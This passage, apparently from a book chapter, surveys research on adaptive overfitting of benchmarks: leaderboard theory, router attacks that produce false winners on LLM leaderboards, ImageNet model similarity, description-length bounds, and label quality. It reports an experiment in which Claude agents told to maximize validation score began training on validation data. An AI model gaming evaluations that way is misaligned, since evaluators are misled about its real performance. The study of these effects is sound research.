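The Ladder limits what the organizer releases. Another approach is to assume that researchers see all the feedback but can't make full use of it. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models such a researcher as an analyst whose memory is a list of numbers. Each new answer from the data updates the memory, and the analyst chooses the next question based on the memory alone.

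A "progressive" analyst gives more weight to recent answers than to old ones. If two such analysts have different memories and then receive the same answer, the distance between their memories shrinks to at most λ times its previous value, where λ is less than 1. If the memories start at a distance of 1, the distance falls below 0.001 within ten rounds for λ = 0.5, 66 rounds for λ = 0.9, and 688 rounds for λ = 0.99.

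Zrnic and Hardt then assume that memory has limited precision. If it stores numbers only in steps of 0.001, smaller differences are lost, so an analyst with λ = 0.5 behaves as if only the last ten or so answers existed. Ten answers contain few bits, so the counting argument works again. If K is the number of answers that still matter and each question asks for a single number, the error after t questions is of order √(K log t / n), apart from further logarithmic factors. For fixed λ, this error grows with t no faster than if the analyst had chosen all questions in advance. As λ approaches 1, K grows until the bound no longer protects against overfitting.

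A conservative analyst has the opposite bias. Early answers shape the analyst's memory, and later ones change it less and less, until they no longer change it at all. Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for these analysts, provided the organizer adds noise to the answers. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, behaves like this when its steps shrink over time. It uses the same training data at every step, and Zrnic and Hardt suggest that this conservative behavior may help explain why it overfits less than one might expect.

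Both results depend on the details of their assumptions. Without limited precision, either kind of analyst can overfit as badly as one who remembers everything, because faint traces of old answers remain and a clever analyst could still read them. An analyst who sees only the last few questions and answers can also overfit as badly as one with the full record, because a question can itself carry information about earlier ones.

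This last point is a problem for applying the theory to machine learning research. A researcher may have forgotten every score from five years ago and still start from a network whose design depended on those scores. Published code preserves their influence, which the theory requires to fade. Zrnic and Hardt argue that limited precision is realistic, since computers round numbers and people look only at the first few digits, but they present the human biases as analogies and don't measure them in researchers. Their paper shows that plausible kinds of behaviour exist between choosing everything in advance and attacking the test set, but whether researchers behave in one of these ways is an empirical question.

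### Several criteria and many ways to be best

The Ladder works because there is only one record to beat. Modern language models get scores for many tasks, as well as for safety and cost, and different users care about different combinations. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that have to serve all these users.

In their setting, each model has an error rate on each of d criteria. A user may ask for any weighting of the criteria that adds up to 1, and the leaderboard reports the best weighted score so far. They illustrate the difficulty with three models and two criteria, with error rates given here as percentages.

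| Model | Error on criterion 1 | Error on criterion 2 | Equal weights | Criterion 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 10 |

With equal weights, model 2 beats model 1 by ten points and model 3 is no improvement. An ordinary Ladder that used this average would publish nothing about model 3. But for a user who cares only about criterion 2, model 3 is the best so far by 30 points, so a leaderboard that serves this user has to report it. When submitted, each of the three models is the best so far under some weighting.

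With a single score, every record uses up part of a limited range. If each record must beat the last by ten points, there can be at most 11. With several criteria, a model can set a record under one weighting without changing the records under other weightings. If users may only ask about one criterion at a time, the maximum number of records for ten criteria is 101. If they may ask for any weighting, the maximum grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

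Allouah and Duchi call this maximum the frontier capacity and show that it largely determines how big the test set has to be. For a fixed level of accuracy and confidence, and k submissions, the required size is

- of order log k, if the number of criteria is fixed;
- of order √k, once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log k.

For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. The theorem doesn't specify the constants, so we can't use it to calculate how many criteria would be too many for a real benchmark. But answering k arbitrary adaptive questions also requires a test set whose size grows with √k, so with enough criteria the Ladder loses its advantage.

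Their proof uses the leaderboard to answer such questions. It ties each question to a model that is certain to lead under some weighting, so the leaderboard has to publish that model's score, from which the answer can be calculated. Naming only the winner doesn't prevent this. An attacker can submit one model whose score depends on the unknown answer and another whose score is known, see which wins, and repeat, halving the range of possible answers each time.

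Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to this setting. Their Frontier Ladder keeps a model's results if the model beats the earlier ones by a margin under any allowed weighting, and adds noise to the results it keeps. It matches the lower limit fairly closely when there are few criteria. With many criteria, an organizer does better by adding noise to every answer, the method Dwork and colleagues had proposed.

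This result barely weakens the Ladder explanation for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where researchers mostly competed on a single accuracy figure. But it means we can't assume the same protection for benchmarks that report many scores.

### Attacks on language model benchmarks

To test whether the danger exists in practice, Allouah and Duchi ran an attack on saved results from four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They chose two language models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", each of which uses a random rule to send each question to one of the two. They didn't need to run the models again, because the benchmarks had published both models' scores on every question.

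The attacker submitted these routers and received one of two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the leaderboard published a router's average only if that average set a new record. With multi-criteria feedback, it published a router's results on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. The attacker then took a majority vote of the published routers that looked useful, much as in the boosting attack, and submitted the result.

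They repeated this 250 times for each benchmark and also scored the final router on questions the attacker had never used. A false winner is a final router that ranked above every genuine model on the reused questions but not on the unused ones.

| Benchmark | Routers submitted | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
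| LiveBench | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router came first on the unused questions in any trial. The gap between published and actual best scores was also about twice as large with several criteria as with a single score. Its 90th percentile averaged 8.4 points across the benchmarks, compared with 4.1.

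Even the single-score leaderboard produced a false winner about half the time. It published every new record, however small, without the margin that the Ladder depends on. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell from 56% to 8.4%. With several criteria, the same margin only reduced it from 93% to 67%. Larger margins produced even fewer false winners, but they can also hide real improvements.

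Developers don't build language models by submitting 32,768 random routers, and Allouah and Duchi say their work shows a vulnerability but doesn't measure how often ordinary development runs into it. Real models may rarely alternate as the best in the way their proof requires. But they note that language model rankings now matter a great deal commercially, which gives developers a reason to game them. They say that to find out what happens in practice, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided the design of later models and then check whether the gains persist on new questions.

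## Second explanation: the models tried are few and alike

Overfitting would be hard if the models researchers could submit were all nearly the same, even if they used every decimal of every score. Two models that get the same pictures right receive the same score, so nobody gains by luck when choosing between them. ImageNet models agree far more than their accuracy alone would require. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, which makes it hard to work out labels from scores, and a page of instructions is enough to reproduce some of its best-known models. All three facts limit adaptive overfitting, but to very different degrees.

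### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues compared 66 of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had collected. For each of the 2,145 pairs, they measured the share of validation images that both models got right or both got wrong. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models had the same accuracies but made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 28% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on about 5%.

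To see how this affects luck, take two models that both have a population accuracy of 76%. The first gains on the second whenever only the first is right, and loses ground whenever only the second is right. If this happens on a share d of the images, the difference between their scores on n images has a standard deviation of

√(d / n).

If two models are each 76% accurate and make independent errors, the share of images that only one of them classifies correctly, d, is 2 × 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.365. The standard deviation of the difference between their measured accuracies is then 0.27 percentage points on 50,000 images. If d is only 10%, the standard deviation is 0.14 points.

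Similarity among models also reduces how much luck inflates the top score. Among 1,000 equally good models with independent errors, the top score would be about 0.6 points too high on average. If every pair of models differed on 10% of the images, it would be about 0.3 points too high, because the models would share most of the chance error in their scores.

Similar models can still differ in quality. Mania and colleagues point out that two models that are 85% similar can be as much as 15 points apart in accuracy if one is right on every image where they differ.

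### How many similar models a test set can support

The standard guarantee for a fixed list of models adds up each model's chance of getting a misleading score. This sum is too pessimistic when models are alike, because a test set that happens to flatter one model will flatter its near-copies as well. Mania and colleagues therefore replace most of the list with a smaller set of N representatives. Every model on the list needs one representative that is at least as accurate and one that is at most as accurate, and it must agree with each of them on a share of at least η of examples. For k models, the probability that any score misses its model's population accuracy by more than ε is then at most

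2N · e^(−nε²/2) + 2k · e^(−(nε/4) · ln(1 + ε/(4(1−η)))).

The first term is the risk that a representative gets a misleading score. The second is the risk that some model's score strays from its representative's. When η is close to 1, the logarithm is large and the second term stays small even for a very long list of models.

For ImageNet, they replaced this formula with a sharper numerical calculation. With 50,000 images and models at 75.6% accuracy, the standard guarantee allows 257,397 models before the chance that any model's measured accuracy is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. If every pair of models is at least 85% similar, the number is about four times as large. This gain is modest because the margin of error depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. For a fixed number of models, this similarity narrows the margin by about 5%.

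The number rises to about 100 million if we also assume that some images are so easy that every model gets them right, and that models err independently on all the others. Real models share mistakes on the hard images too, and Mania and colleagues argue that this probably makes the true number even higher. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, object that the assumption is difficult to verify.

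Automated searches also produce similar models. Mania and colleagues ran DARTS on CIFAR-10. DARTS is a program that searches for good network designs, using earlier results as a guide. Twenty randomly chosen designs from this search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and were 97.5% similar, compared with the 93.8% expected if their errors were independent. This similarity lets researchers test about ten times as many models as the standard guarantee allows, or 16,000 times as many under the easy-and-hard assumption.

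These numbers apply to models fixed in advance. When each model depends on earlier scores, the list has to include every model the researcher might have submitted under any sequence of scores, which can be as many as (n + 1)^(k−1) models. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity helps here too, but the required similarity rises quickly with the number of submissions. For 100 submissions and 50,000 images, their formula can lower the worst-case error from 29 points to about 9 if the representatives agree with the models on 98.5% of examples. For 1,000 submissions, a comparable improvement requires 99.98% agreement and still leaves an error of about 17 points. They don't show that ImageNet models are this similar, so their theory mainly explains why picking the best of many models fixed in advance does little harm.

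### Guessing labels among 1,000 classes

An attacker can see from a score how many guesses were right. On a two-class test, an attacker who learns that a guess is wrong also learns the correct label, but with 1,000 classes, 999 labels remain possible.

Random guesses also produce smaller lucky gains when there are many classes. On 50,000 images with two classes, a random list of labels gets 25,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of 112. With 1,000 equally common classes, it gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 7. The boosting attack relies on adding up these lucky gains, which are much smaller with 1,000 classes.

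Feldman and colleagues turned this into a limit on any attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels. After k queries, the attacker has seen one of at most (n + 1)^k possible sequences of scores, so there are at most that many final lists of labels to choose from. With m classes, any list written in advance exceeds the expected accuracy of 1/m by more than ε with probability at most

e^(−mnε² / (2 + mε)).

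Multiplying the two and solving for ε gives a limit on the inflation of order

max{ √(k ln n / (mn)), k ln n / n }.

As long as the first expression is larger, the number of queries the attacker needs to reach a given inflation is proportional to m. Feldman and colleagues found this surprising, because a label doesn't contain much more information when there are more classes. Writing down a label takes one bit with two classes and only ten bits with 1,000.

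Acharya and Suresh proved in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) that attackers can reach this limit, up to logarithmic factors. With one query, their attacker labels every image as class 1. If the score is at least 1/m, the attacker submits the same labels as the final answer. Otherwise, the final answer labels every image as class 2. With more queries, the attacker divides the images into groups and does much the same in each. As in the boosting attack, only the final answer has to depend on the scores.

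Extra classes make a test harder to attack only up to a point. The first expression is larger only while the inflation is below about 1/m, which is ten points on CIFAR-10 but a tenth of a point on ImageNet. Above that level, an attacker can gain roughly one image per query, whatever the number of classes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, raising an ImageNet score by one point therefore takes about 500 queries, while the boosting attack would need about 50 on a two-class test of the same size. ImageNet is thus about ten times harder to attack, although it has 500 times as many classes.

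Feldman and colleagues achieved their three-point gain on ImageNet by narrowing the problem in two steps. Each version of their attack started from the same standard network and used 5,200 queries.

| What the attacker tried to improve | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 images, any of the 1,000 classes | 0.42 |
| The 10,000 images the network was least sure of, any class | 1.44 |
| The same 10,000 images, only the network's two likeliest classes | 3.0 |

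The last two rows use the same images and differ only in the number of candidate labels, but the gain doubles between them. So the number of classes does affect the gain on a real benchmark.

### Counting recipes instead of models

Researchers choose a recipe for an ImageNet network, which covers its design and how to train it. The weights then follow from the recipe, the training images and a random starting point. There are far fewer recipes than possible settings of the weights. A trained network has millions of weights, and a list of all their possible settings would be too long for the guarantee for fixed lists to be useful.

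If a recipe takes B bits to write down, there are at most 2^B such recipes. The counting argument that protects the Ladder therefore works for finished recipes as well as for feedback, as long as the reader who turns the bits into a model knows nothing about the test set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's test score is within ε of its population accuracy, where

ε = √( (B ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

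This holds no matter how many models people tried or how cleverly they used the scores, as long as the winning model has a short description. With a 426-bit description and 50,000 images, ε is 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The length of a description depends on what the reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who, like Rip van Winkle, knows everything discovered before the test set was created and nothing since. This referee understands "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum is older than ImageNet. But the description has to spell out the formula for batch normalization, which takes about 100 bits, because researchers only invented this way of rescaling the values inside a network in 2015, and it may have become popular because it raised scores on existing test sets.

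Arora and Zhang wrote such descriptions for two ImageNet networks. They counted the English parts either as one bit per character, because English text is very predictable, or as ten bits per word from a restricted technical vocabulary. They also made estimates both with and without assuming that the referee already knew AlexNet. The referee might know it because its makers had developed it on data from 2010 and published the details in a paper due before the 2012 contest began. The table gives the shortest and longest estimates, with limits that hold at 95% confidence. All error rates are top-5.

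| Network | Observed error | Shortest description | Population error at most | Longest description | Population error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.5% | 426 bits | 7.4% | 1,032 bits | 9.5% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.3% | 362 bits | 8.1% | 980 bits | 10.4% |

The limits are tighter than the simple formula suggests because these networks make few errors, and the frequency of a rare event varies less from sample to sample. These limits rule out that most of the progress on ImageNet was false. But scores could still be inflated by three to five points, and the limits can't show that ResNet-152 is better than DenseNet-264.

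The boosting attack shows why several hundred bits are not negligible. If 1,000 random lists are fixed in advance, describing their majority vote takes 1,000 bits, one per list to say whether to reverse it. That is about as many bits as in the longer estimates for the two networks, and on a two-class test with 50,000 labels the vote would inflate the score by about 4.5 points. A short description therefore limits how much a score can be inflated, but doesn't rule out inflation.

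### Passing a strategy through 32 tokens

AI research agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments on their own, start each run with only their training and instructions, whereas human researchers can't forget what they have learned since 2012. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used this fresh start to test how much information about a validation set ends up in a successful strategy. All their agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The validation set served as the reused test set, and a separate holdout, which no agent saw, provided the fresh scores.

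1. An explorer agent edits a training script, trains a model, and receives its validation score. It repeats this up to several hundred times.
2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, a compressor agent reads the full account of the search and summarizes the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Other agents may check the draft for missing or ambiguous details.
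3. A reproducer agent receives only the summary, the training data and some basic code. It trains a model without seeing any validation results, and may not tune the settings.

The summaries are terse. One for CIFAR-10 lists the layers of a small network, the size of its training steps and a few other settings. One for language modelling is a string of abbreviations that only a specialist could read.

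| Task | Validation examples | Records matched with 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (synthetic data) | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Folktables (predicting income) | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative sentiment) | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| WikiText-103 (language modelling) | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |
| Generating CIFAR-100 images | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
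| ImageNet | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |

The reproducers matched the explorer at 38 of 41 records with either 32 or 64 tokens. The explorers' validation and holdout scores also stayed close on all eight tasks. In a separate test on WikiText, a strategy with about 30 unusual choices performed just as well after the compressor cut it to 16 tokens. At eight tokens, performance fell sharply because the summary left out details such as the batch size.

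Bertran and colleagues define "matched" generously. They count a record as matched if the explorer's result is no more than 5% better in relative terms. A reproducer with 90% accuracy would therefore match an explorer with 94%, despite making about two-thirds more errors.

They also gave some reproducers a blank summary, to test how well they could do with general knowledge alone. These reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt. They averaged 79.2% on Folktables and 91.1% on SST-2, while the best models from the one-bit runs described below reached 81.9% and 94.3%. A blank summary would therefore pass the 5% test on both tasks, so the matches there are weak evidence of what the 32 tokens contributed. The gene expression task is more informative, because blank summaries gave only 62% and the best model reached 75%. The blank test covered six tasks and left out CIFAR-10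 and ImageNet.

The formal guarantee for 32 tokens is weak. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, the counting argument allows an error of about 6 points with 50,000 validation examples and 20 points with 5,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it treats a random string of tokens as just as likely as a sensible recipe. The guarantee also applies only to the reproducer's model. The explorer's model could still have an inflated score, though a close match makes that less plausible.

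### One bit of feedback

In a second experiment, the explorer received only a yes or no after each submission, for whether the new model had beaten the best one so far, instead of a score. This is a simplified version of the Ladder that publishes no scores and requires no minimum improvement.

Bertran and colleagues ran each version three times per task. On all eight tasks, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on the holdout as those with full scores, or slightly better. The researchers suggest that the useful choices are between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to detect without exact scores.

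One-bit feedback also gives a much better guarantee, and this one does cover the explorer's own models. The explorer could make at most 50 submissions and set at most seven records. The first submission always sets a record, so by its seventh record the explorer can have learned only which of the other 49 submissions set the remaining six. There are about 14 million possibilities, or 24 bits. For 5,000 examples, this gives a margin of 4.7 points at 95% confidence. Taking the model's accuracy into account reduces the margin to 2.5 points or less on all five classification tasks. Validation and holdout accuracy actually differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

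### False gains that don't reproduce

If short summaries convey only real improvements, a reproducer should fail to match an explorer whose gains are false. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave the explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them their only objective was to maximize the validation score. They also made several tasks easier to overfit. For CIFAR-10, for example, they used only 200 validation images and corrupted 10% of the training and validation labels.

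The explorers soon began training on the validation data. In 38 of 102 records, the validation result was better than the holdout result by a relative margin of more than 10%. In all 38 cases, reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer. They also failed in 6 of the other 64, so a failure to reproduce is a good but imperfect sign of overfitting.

This test is less demanding than it looks. Training on the validation data is contamination, and the reproducers could hardly have kept its benefit without those examples, whatever the summary contained. A more relevant test would use explorers that overfit through scores alone, as the boosting attack does. In principle, a 128-token summary can hold about 2,100 bits, enough to describe the majority vote of 1,000 random lists. A compressor writing ordinary machine learning shorthand probably wouldn't produce such a summary, but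 the experiment doesn't test this.

### Which explanations the results can separate

A benchmark can resist overfitting without having many classes. Folktables and SST-2 have only two each, and the explorers didn't noticeably overfit on them either. But these tasks were not very vulnerable to begin with. With 300 scores, even the boosting attack would inflate the result by only about 2.5 points on Folktables and 4 on SST-2.

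The one-bit experiment is weak evidence for or against the limited-feedback explanation. Explorers who saw full scores didn't overfit, so withholding the scores can't be what prevented overfitting. The results would be the same whether these explorers ignored most of the detail they saw, as the limited-feedback explanation proposes, or used it but could think only of recipes too simple to fit the quirks of several thousand examples.

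The effects of similarity and short descriptions are even harder to separate, because researchers who write short recipes from the same textbooks and train on the same images will probably end up with similar models. Still, one short recipe run from two random starting points gives models that disagree on some images, so short descriptions don't guarantee similarity. Researchers could ask explorers for strategies that are equally short but make very different mistakes, and see whether overfitting increases. Neither Mania and colleagues nor Bertran and colleagues did this. Both groups regard the explanations as compatible.

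Most large Kaggle competitions showed gaps of about a point or less. The limits from description length are several times larger, so they explain why overfitting couldn't grow without bound, but not why it was so small. The estimate of 0.3 points for the best of 1,000 similar ImageNet models is closer to the observed gaps. But it assumes that people only pick the highest-scoring models and don't use the scores to build new ones, so the similarity explanation seems to depend on some version of the limited-feedback explanation.

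### What the language model already knew

The bounds in the agent experiments assume that information about the validation set can reach the final model only through the summary or the one-bit replies. Bertran and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out another route, which is that Claude may have seen some of the validation data in its own training. They give two reasons to doubt that this affected the results. The explorers improved over many attempts instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when the summary became too short. The researchers also banned pretrained networks on tasks such as ImageNet, because those networks might have learned from the validation images.

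These reasons are fairly convincing against the idea that the agents had memorized the labels. They don't address a subtler leak, in which the language model has learned from published papers which methods do well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An agent with this knowledge might still need many attempts to find the best combination, and would still do worse without a proper summary. Unlike Arora and Zhang's sleeping referee, the reproducers start with knowledge of batch normalization, and the CIFAR-10 summary simply includes an instruction to use it.

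The holdout can't reveal this kind of leak. For CIFAR-10, the validation set and the holdout are random halves of the standard test set, which researchers had been reusing since long before the experiment. If they had adapted their methods to those 10,000 pictures, scores on both halves would be inflated equally and the gap between them would stay small. The experiment measures the overfitting that an agent adds during its own search, but not any overfitting already present in the methods it took from the literature.

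Bertran and colleagues propose repeating the work with data collected after the language model's training ended. The gene expression task comes closest of their eight. They generated its data themselves, so no published method can have adapted to it. The 32-token summaries still worked at all four records.

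## Whether ImageNet gains carry over to other data and better labels

A test set can be free of adaptive overfitting and still be a poor measure of what users want. Population accuracy on ImageNet is the probability that a model gives a new picture the same label that ImageNet's makers would have given it. A user may instead want to diagnose a plant disease or know what a photograph shows. Every model lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, but the ranking hardly changed. ImageNetV2 can't measure the gap between ImageNet accuracy and what users want, because Recht and colleagues copied the original sources and labelling procedure as closely as they could. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* calls this gap a question of external validity, meaning whether results hold on other relevant versions of the same task.

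Models can learn ImageNet's quirks without any feedback from test scores, because the training labels came from much the same procedure as the test labels. Learning those quirks would raise a model's score even on a test set that nobody had looked at for ten years.

### Other pictures from the web

Engineers more often adapt a network trained on ImageNet to a task of their own, which is called transfer learning, than use it to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also transfer better. It took 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% and used each on 12 other datasets, including pictures of food, birds, cars and textures.

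| How they used each network | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kept the network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its last internal layer | 0.99 |
| Continued training the whole network on the new pictures (fine-tuning) | 0.96 |
| Trained the same design from scratch on the new pictures | 0.55 |

These correlations use each network's average over the 12 datasets, which smooths out much of the variation between datasets. The last row is for networks that used nothing learned from ImageNet's pictures, so only their design could carry over. Their correlation was 0.86 on the larger datasets but only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training examples.

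For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the size of ImageNet from noisy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as they could in other respects. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Each model's improvement over earlier ones also correlated strongly between the two datasets. They contrast these results with absolute accuracy, which typically drops sharply after even small changes to a dataset.

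One such drop occurs on LAIONet, where models trained on ImageNet do significantly worse. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, by Shirali and Hardt, compares the two datasets. LAIONet's pictures come from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and were chosen using only their captions. ImageNet's annotators looked at the pictures themselves, which favours stereotypical examples of each class. A caption contains much less information than a picture, so choosing by caption introduces less of this bias.

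In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that introduces his book on benchmarks, Hardt argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another but accuracies do not, which makes rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. In one of his examples, popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, even though CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures and only ten classes. On this view, a model's 80% accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to its accuracy on other datasets, but a higher score than a rival's is good evidence of a better design.

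A ranking can stay the same even when the gains shrink to almost nothing. Improvements on ImageNot were also similar in size to those on ImageNet, which is reassuring, but both datasets take their pictures from the web.

### Camera traps, microscopes and satellites

All 12 datasets in the transfer study also came from the web, often from keyword searches on Flickr or Google. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, therefore chose six datasets collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on each dataset, and tuned the training settings extensively.

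The weakest models did worst, so progress in the early years of ImageNet carried over. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, however, further gains brought little:

| Dataset | Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Locate proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify wild animals | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Detect skin cancer | 0.05 | 0.44 |
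| Cassava | Identify leaf diseases | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| APTOS | Grade diabetic eye damage | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100, a slope of 0.05 means that a ten-point gain on ImageNet corresponds to a half-point gain on the practical task. With at most 19 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant, and none of these does. The data are compatible with either no relationship or a modest positive one.

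A flat line can also mean that a task is too easy. This is probably true of EuroSAT, where every model above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. The eye damage task left room for improvement, but better ImageNet designs didn't raise scores. It is scored by agreement with clinicians' grades, with 1 for perfect agreement. After Fang and colleagues improved two networks with extra data, larger pictures and more varied training images, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the larger ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, scored 0.890. The winning Kaggle entry reached 0.936, and one of the single networks in it reached 0.927.

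Fang and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations for the contrast with the earlier study. Their training sets were similar in size to that study's. Their tasks had at most 28 classes, but CIFAR-10 has only ten, and accuracy on it still correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy when they reran it with their own setup. They suspect that the source of the images matters most, because models that do well on some web images tend to do well on others. For every practical dataset except EuroSAT, a model's average on the other practical datasets helped predict its result, even after accounting for its ImageNet accuracy. So the models differed in some skill that is useful for practical tasks and that ImageNet accuracy did not fully measure.

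The strength of the link with ImageNet also depends on the scoring rule: on the skin cancer data, it was stronger for plain accuracy than for the competition's own measure. None of the six slopes is negative, so on most of the tasks these results look like a weak Goodhart effect rather than a strong one.

### How ImageNet got its labels

Label errors are a separate problem, and they matter even to someone who cares only about ImageNet's own pictures. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traced many of these errors to the labelling procedure. ImageNet's makers typed the name of a class into search engines, and that name became the proposed label of every picture the search returned. Annotators then only ticked the pictures that contained the named object, as they later did for ImageNetV2. They never chose between labels and didn't know what the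 other classes were. An annotator shown a picture of a terrier with the name of a similar breed would probably tick the picture.

Tsipras and colleagues used 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each class, to see what people would choose if they could compare labels. They collected candidate labels from the predictions of ten models and had annotators narrow them down. New annotators then chose a label for each object in a picture and identified the main object.

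More than a fifth of the pictures, 2,156, contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of these, most annotators thought the main object didn't match the ImageNet label. When annotators judged labels one at a time, as in the original procedure, they selected some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of all pictures.

Models still predicted the official label on those 650 pictures much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. One of ImageNet's classes is the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. Its pictures often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent than the helmet, and "military uniform" is also a class. A model can score well by learning that a picture with both usually has the helmet's label. This also raises accuracy on new pictures from the same source, so it would look like real progress on a fresh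 test set.

Tsipras and colleagues also found real improvement. More accurate models made fewer mistakes that people would recognize as mistakes. Untrained annotators accepted the best models' answers almost as often as the official labels, so they can no longer tell whether a new model recognizes objects better or only matches ImageNet's labels better.

### New labels for the same pictures

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the progress holds up with better labels. They used models to suggest labels for the 50,000 validation pictures. For about half of the pictures, all the models agreed with the original label, so the researchers kept it. For the other 24,889, five people judged each suggested label. After dropping the pictures left without a label, the researchers had 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. A model's answer for a picture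 counts as correct if it matches any of that picture's new labels.

Among the weaker half of their models, accuracy on the new labels rose by 0.86 points for each additional point on the old ones, compared with 0.51 points among the stronger half. The table shows this change using four of the models, including Noisy Student, the best single model they tested. The last column repeats the ratio on the probit scale, which corrects for gains being harder to make near 100%.

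| Step | Gain on original labels | Gain on new labels | Ratio | Ratio on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to VGG-16 | 15.2 | 16.1 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-152 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| ResNet-152 to Noisy Student | 10.1 | 5.8 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Models score higher on the new labels, so their gains inevitably flatten somewhat as they near the maximum score. A probit scale removes only part of this flattening. Errors in the new labels may explain some of the rest, because they lower strong models' scores more noticeably.

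The original ImageNet labels would score 90.0% if graded as predictions against the new labels, and Noisy Student scored 90.6%. Once a model is about as reliable as the labels used to grade it, matching those labels more closely will sometimes mean giving a worse answer.

Beyer and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that models had learned quirks in the original labels. They compared models with a hypothetical "unbiased oracle" that picks at random from all the correct labels for a picture. On pictures from the desktop computer class, which usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, the oracle would match the original label 30% of the time, while Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. The best models generally beat the oracle across 253 classes with this kind of ambiguity, and Beyer and colleagues concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting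 biases in the labels.

This inference needs more evidence. A model that always names the most prominent object would also beat a random choice if the official label usually names that object, and that would not be a quirk. VGG-16, a much older network, already matched the label on 60% of the desktop pictures. The 650 pictures from Tsipras and colleagues are better evidence, because the models tended to predict the official label even though people considered another object more prominent.

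### The labels from 2026

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set from scratch. Seven trained annotators studied related classes together, rewrote unclear definitions, and drew boxes around the objects, with suggestions from models. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. 3.8% of the pictures contain no object from any ImageNet class, and another 8.3% contain one but are labelled as something else. A third of the pictures have more than one valid label. These figures depend on the definition and the annotators, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an earlier label error estimate of about 20%.

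They then scored ten current models on the pictures with at least one valid label. The table below shows six of those models. Volkov and colleagues call the first four supervised models. SigLIP2-g learned from pictures paired with text, and GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose language model that accepts images. The last two columns cover only pictures with exactly one valid label.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | New labels, where the original was right | New labels, where the original was wrong |
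|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 96.9 | 35.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 36.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 93.8 | 36.7 |
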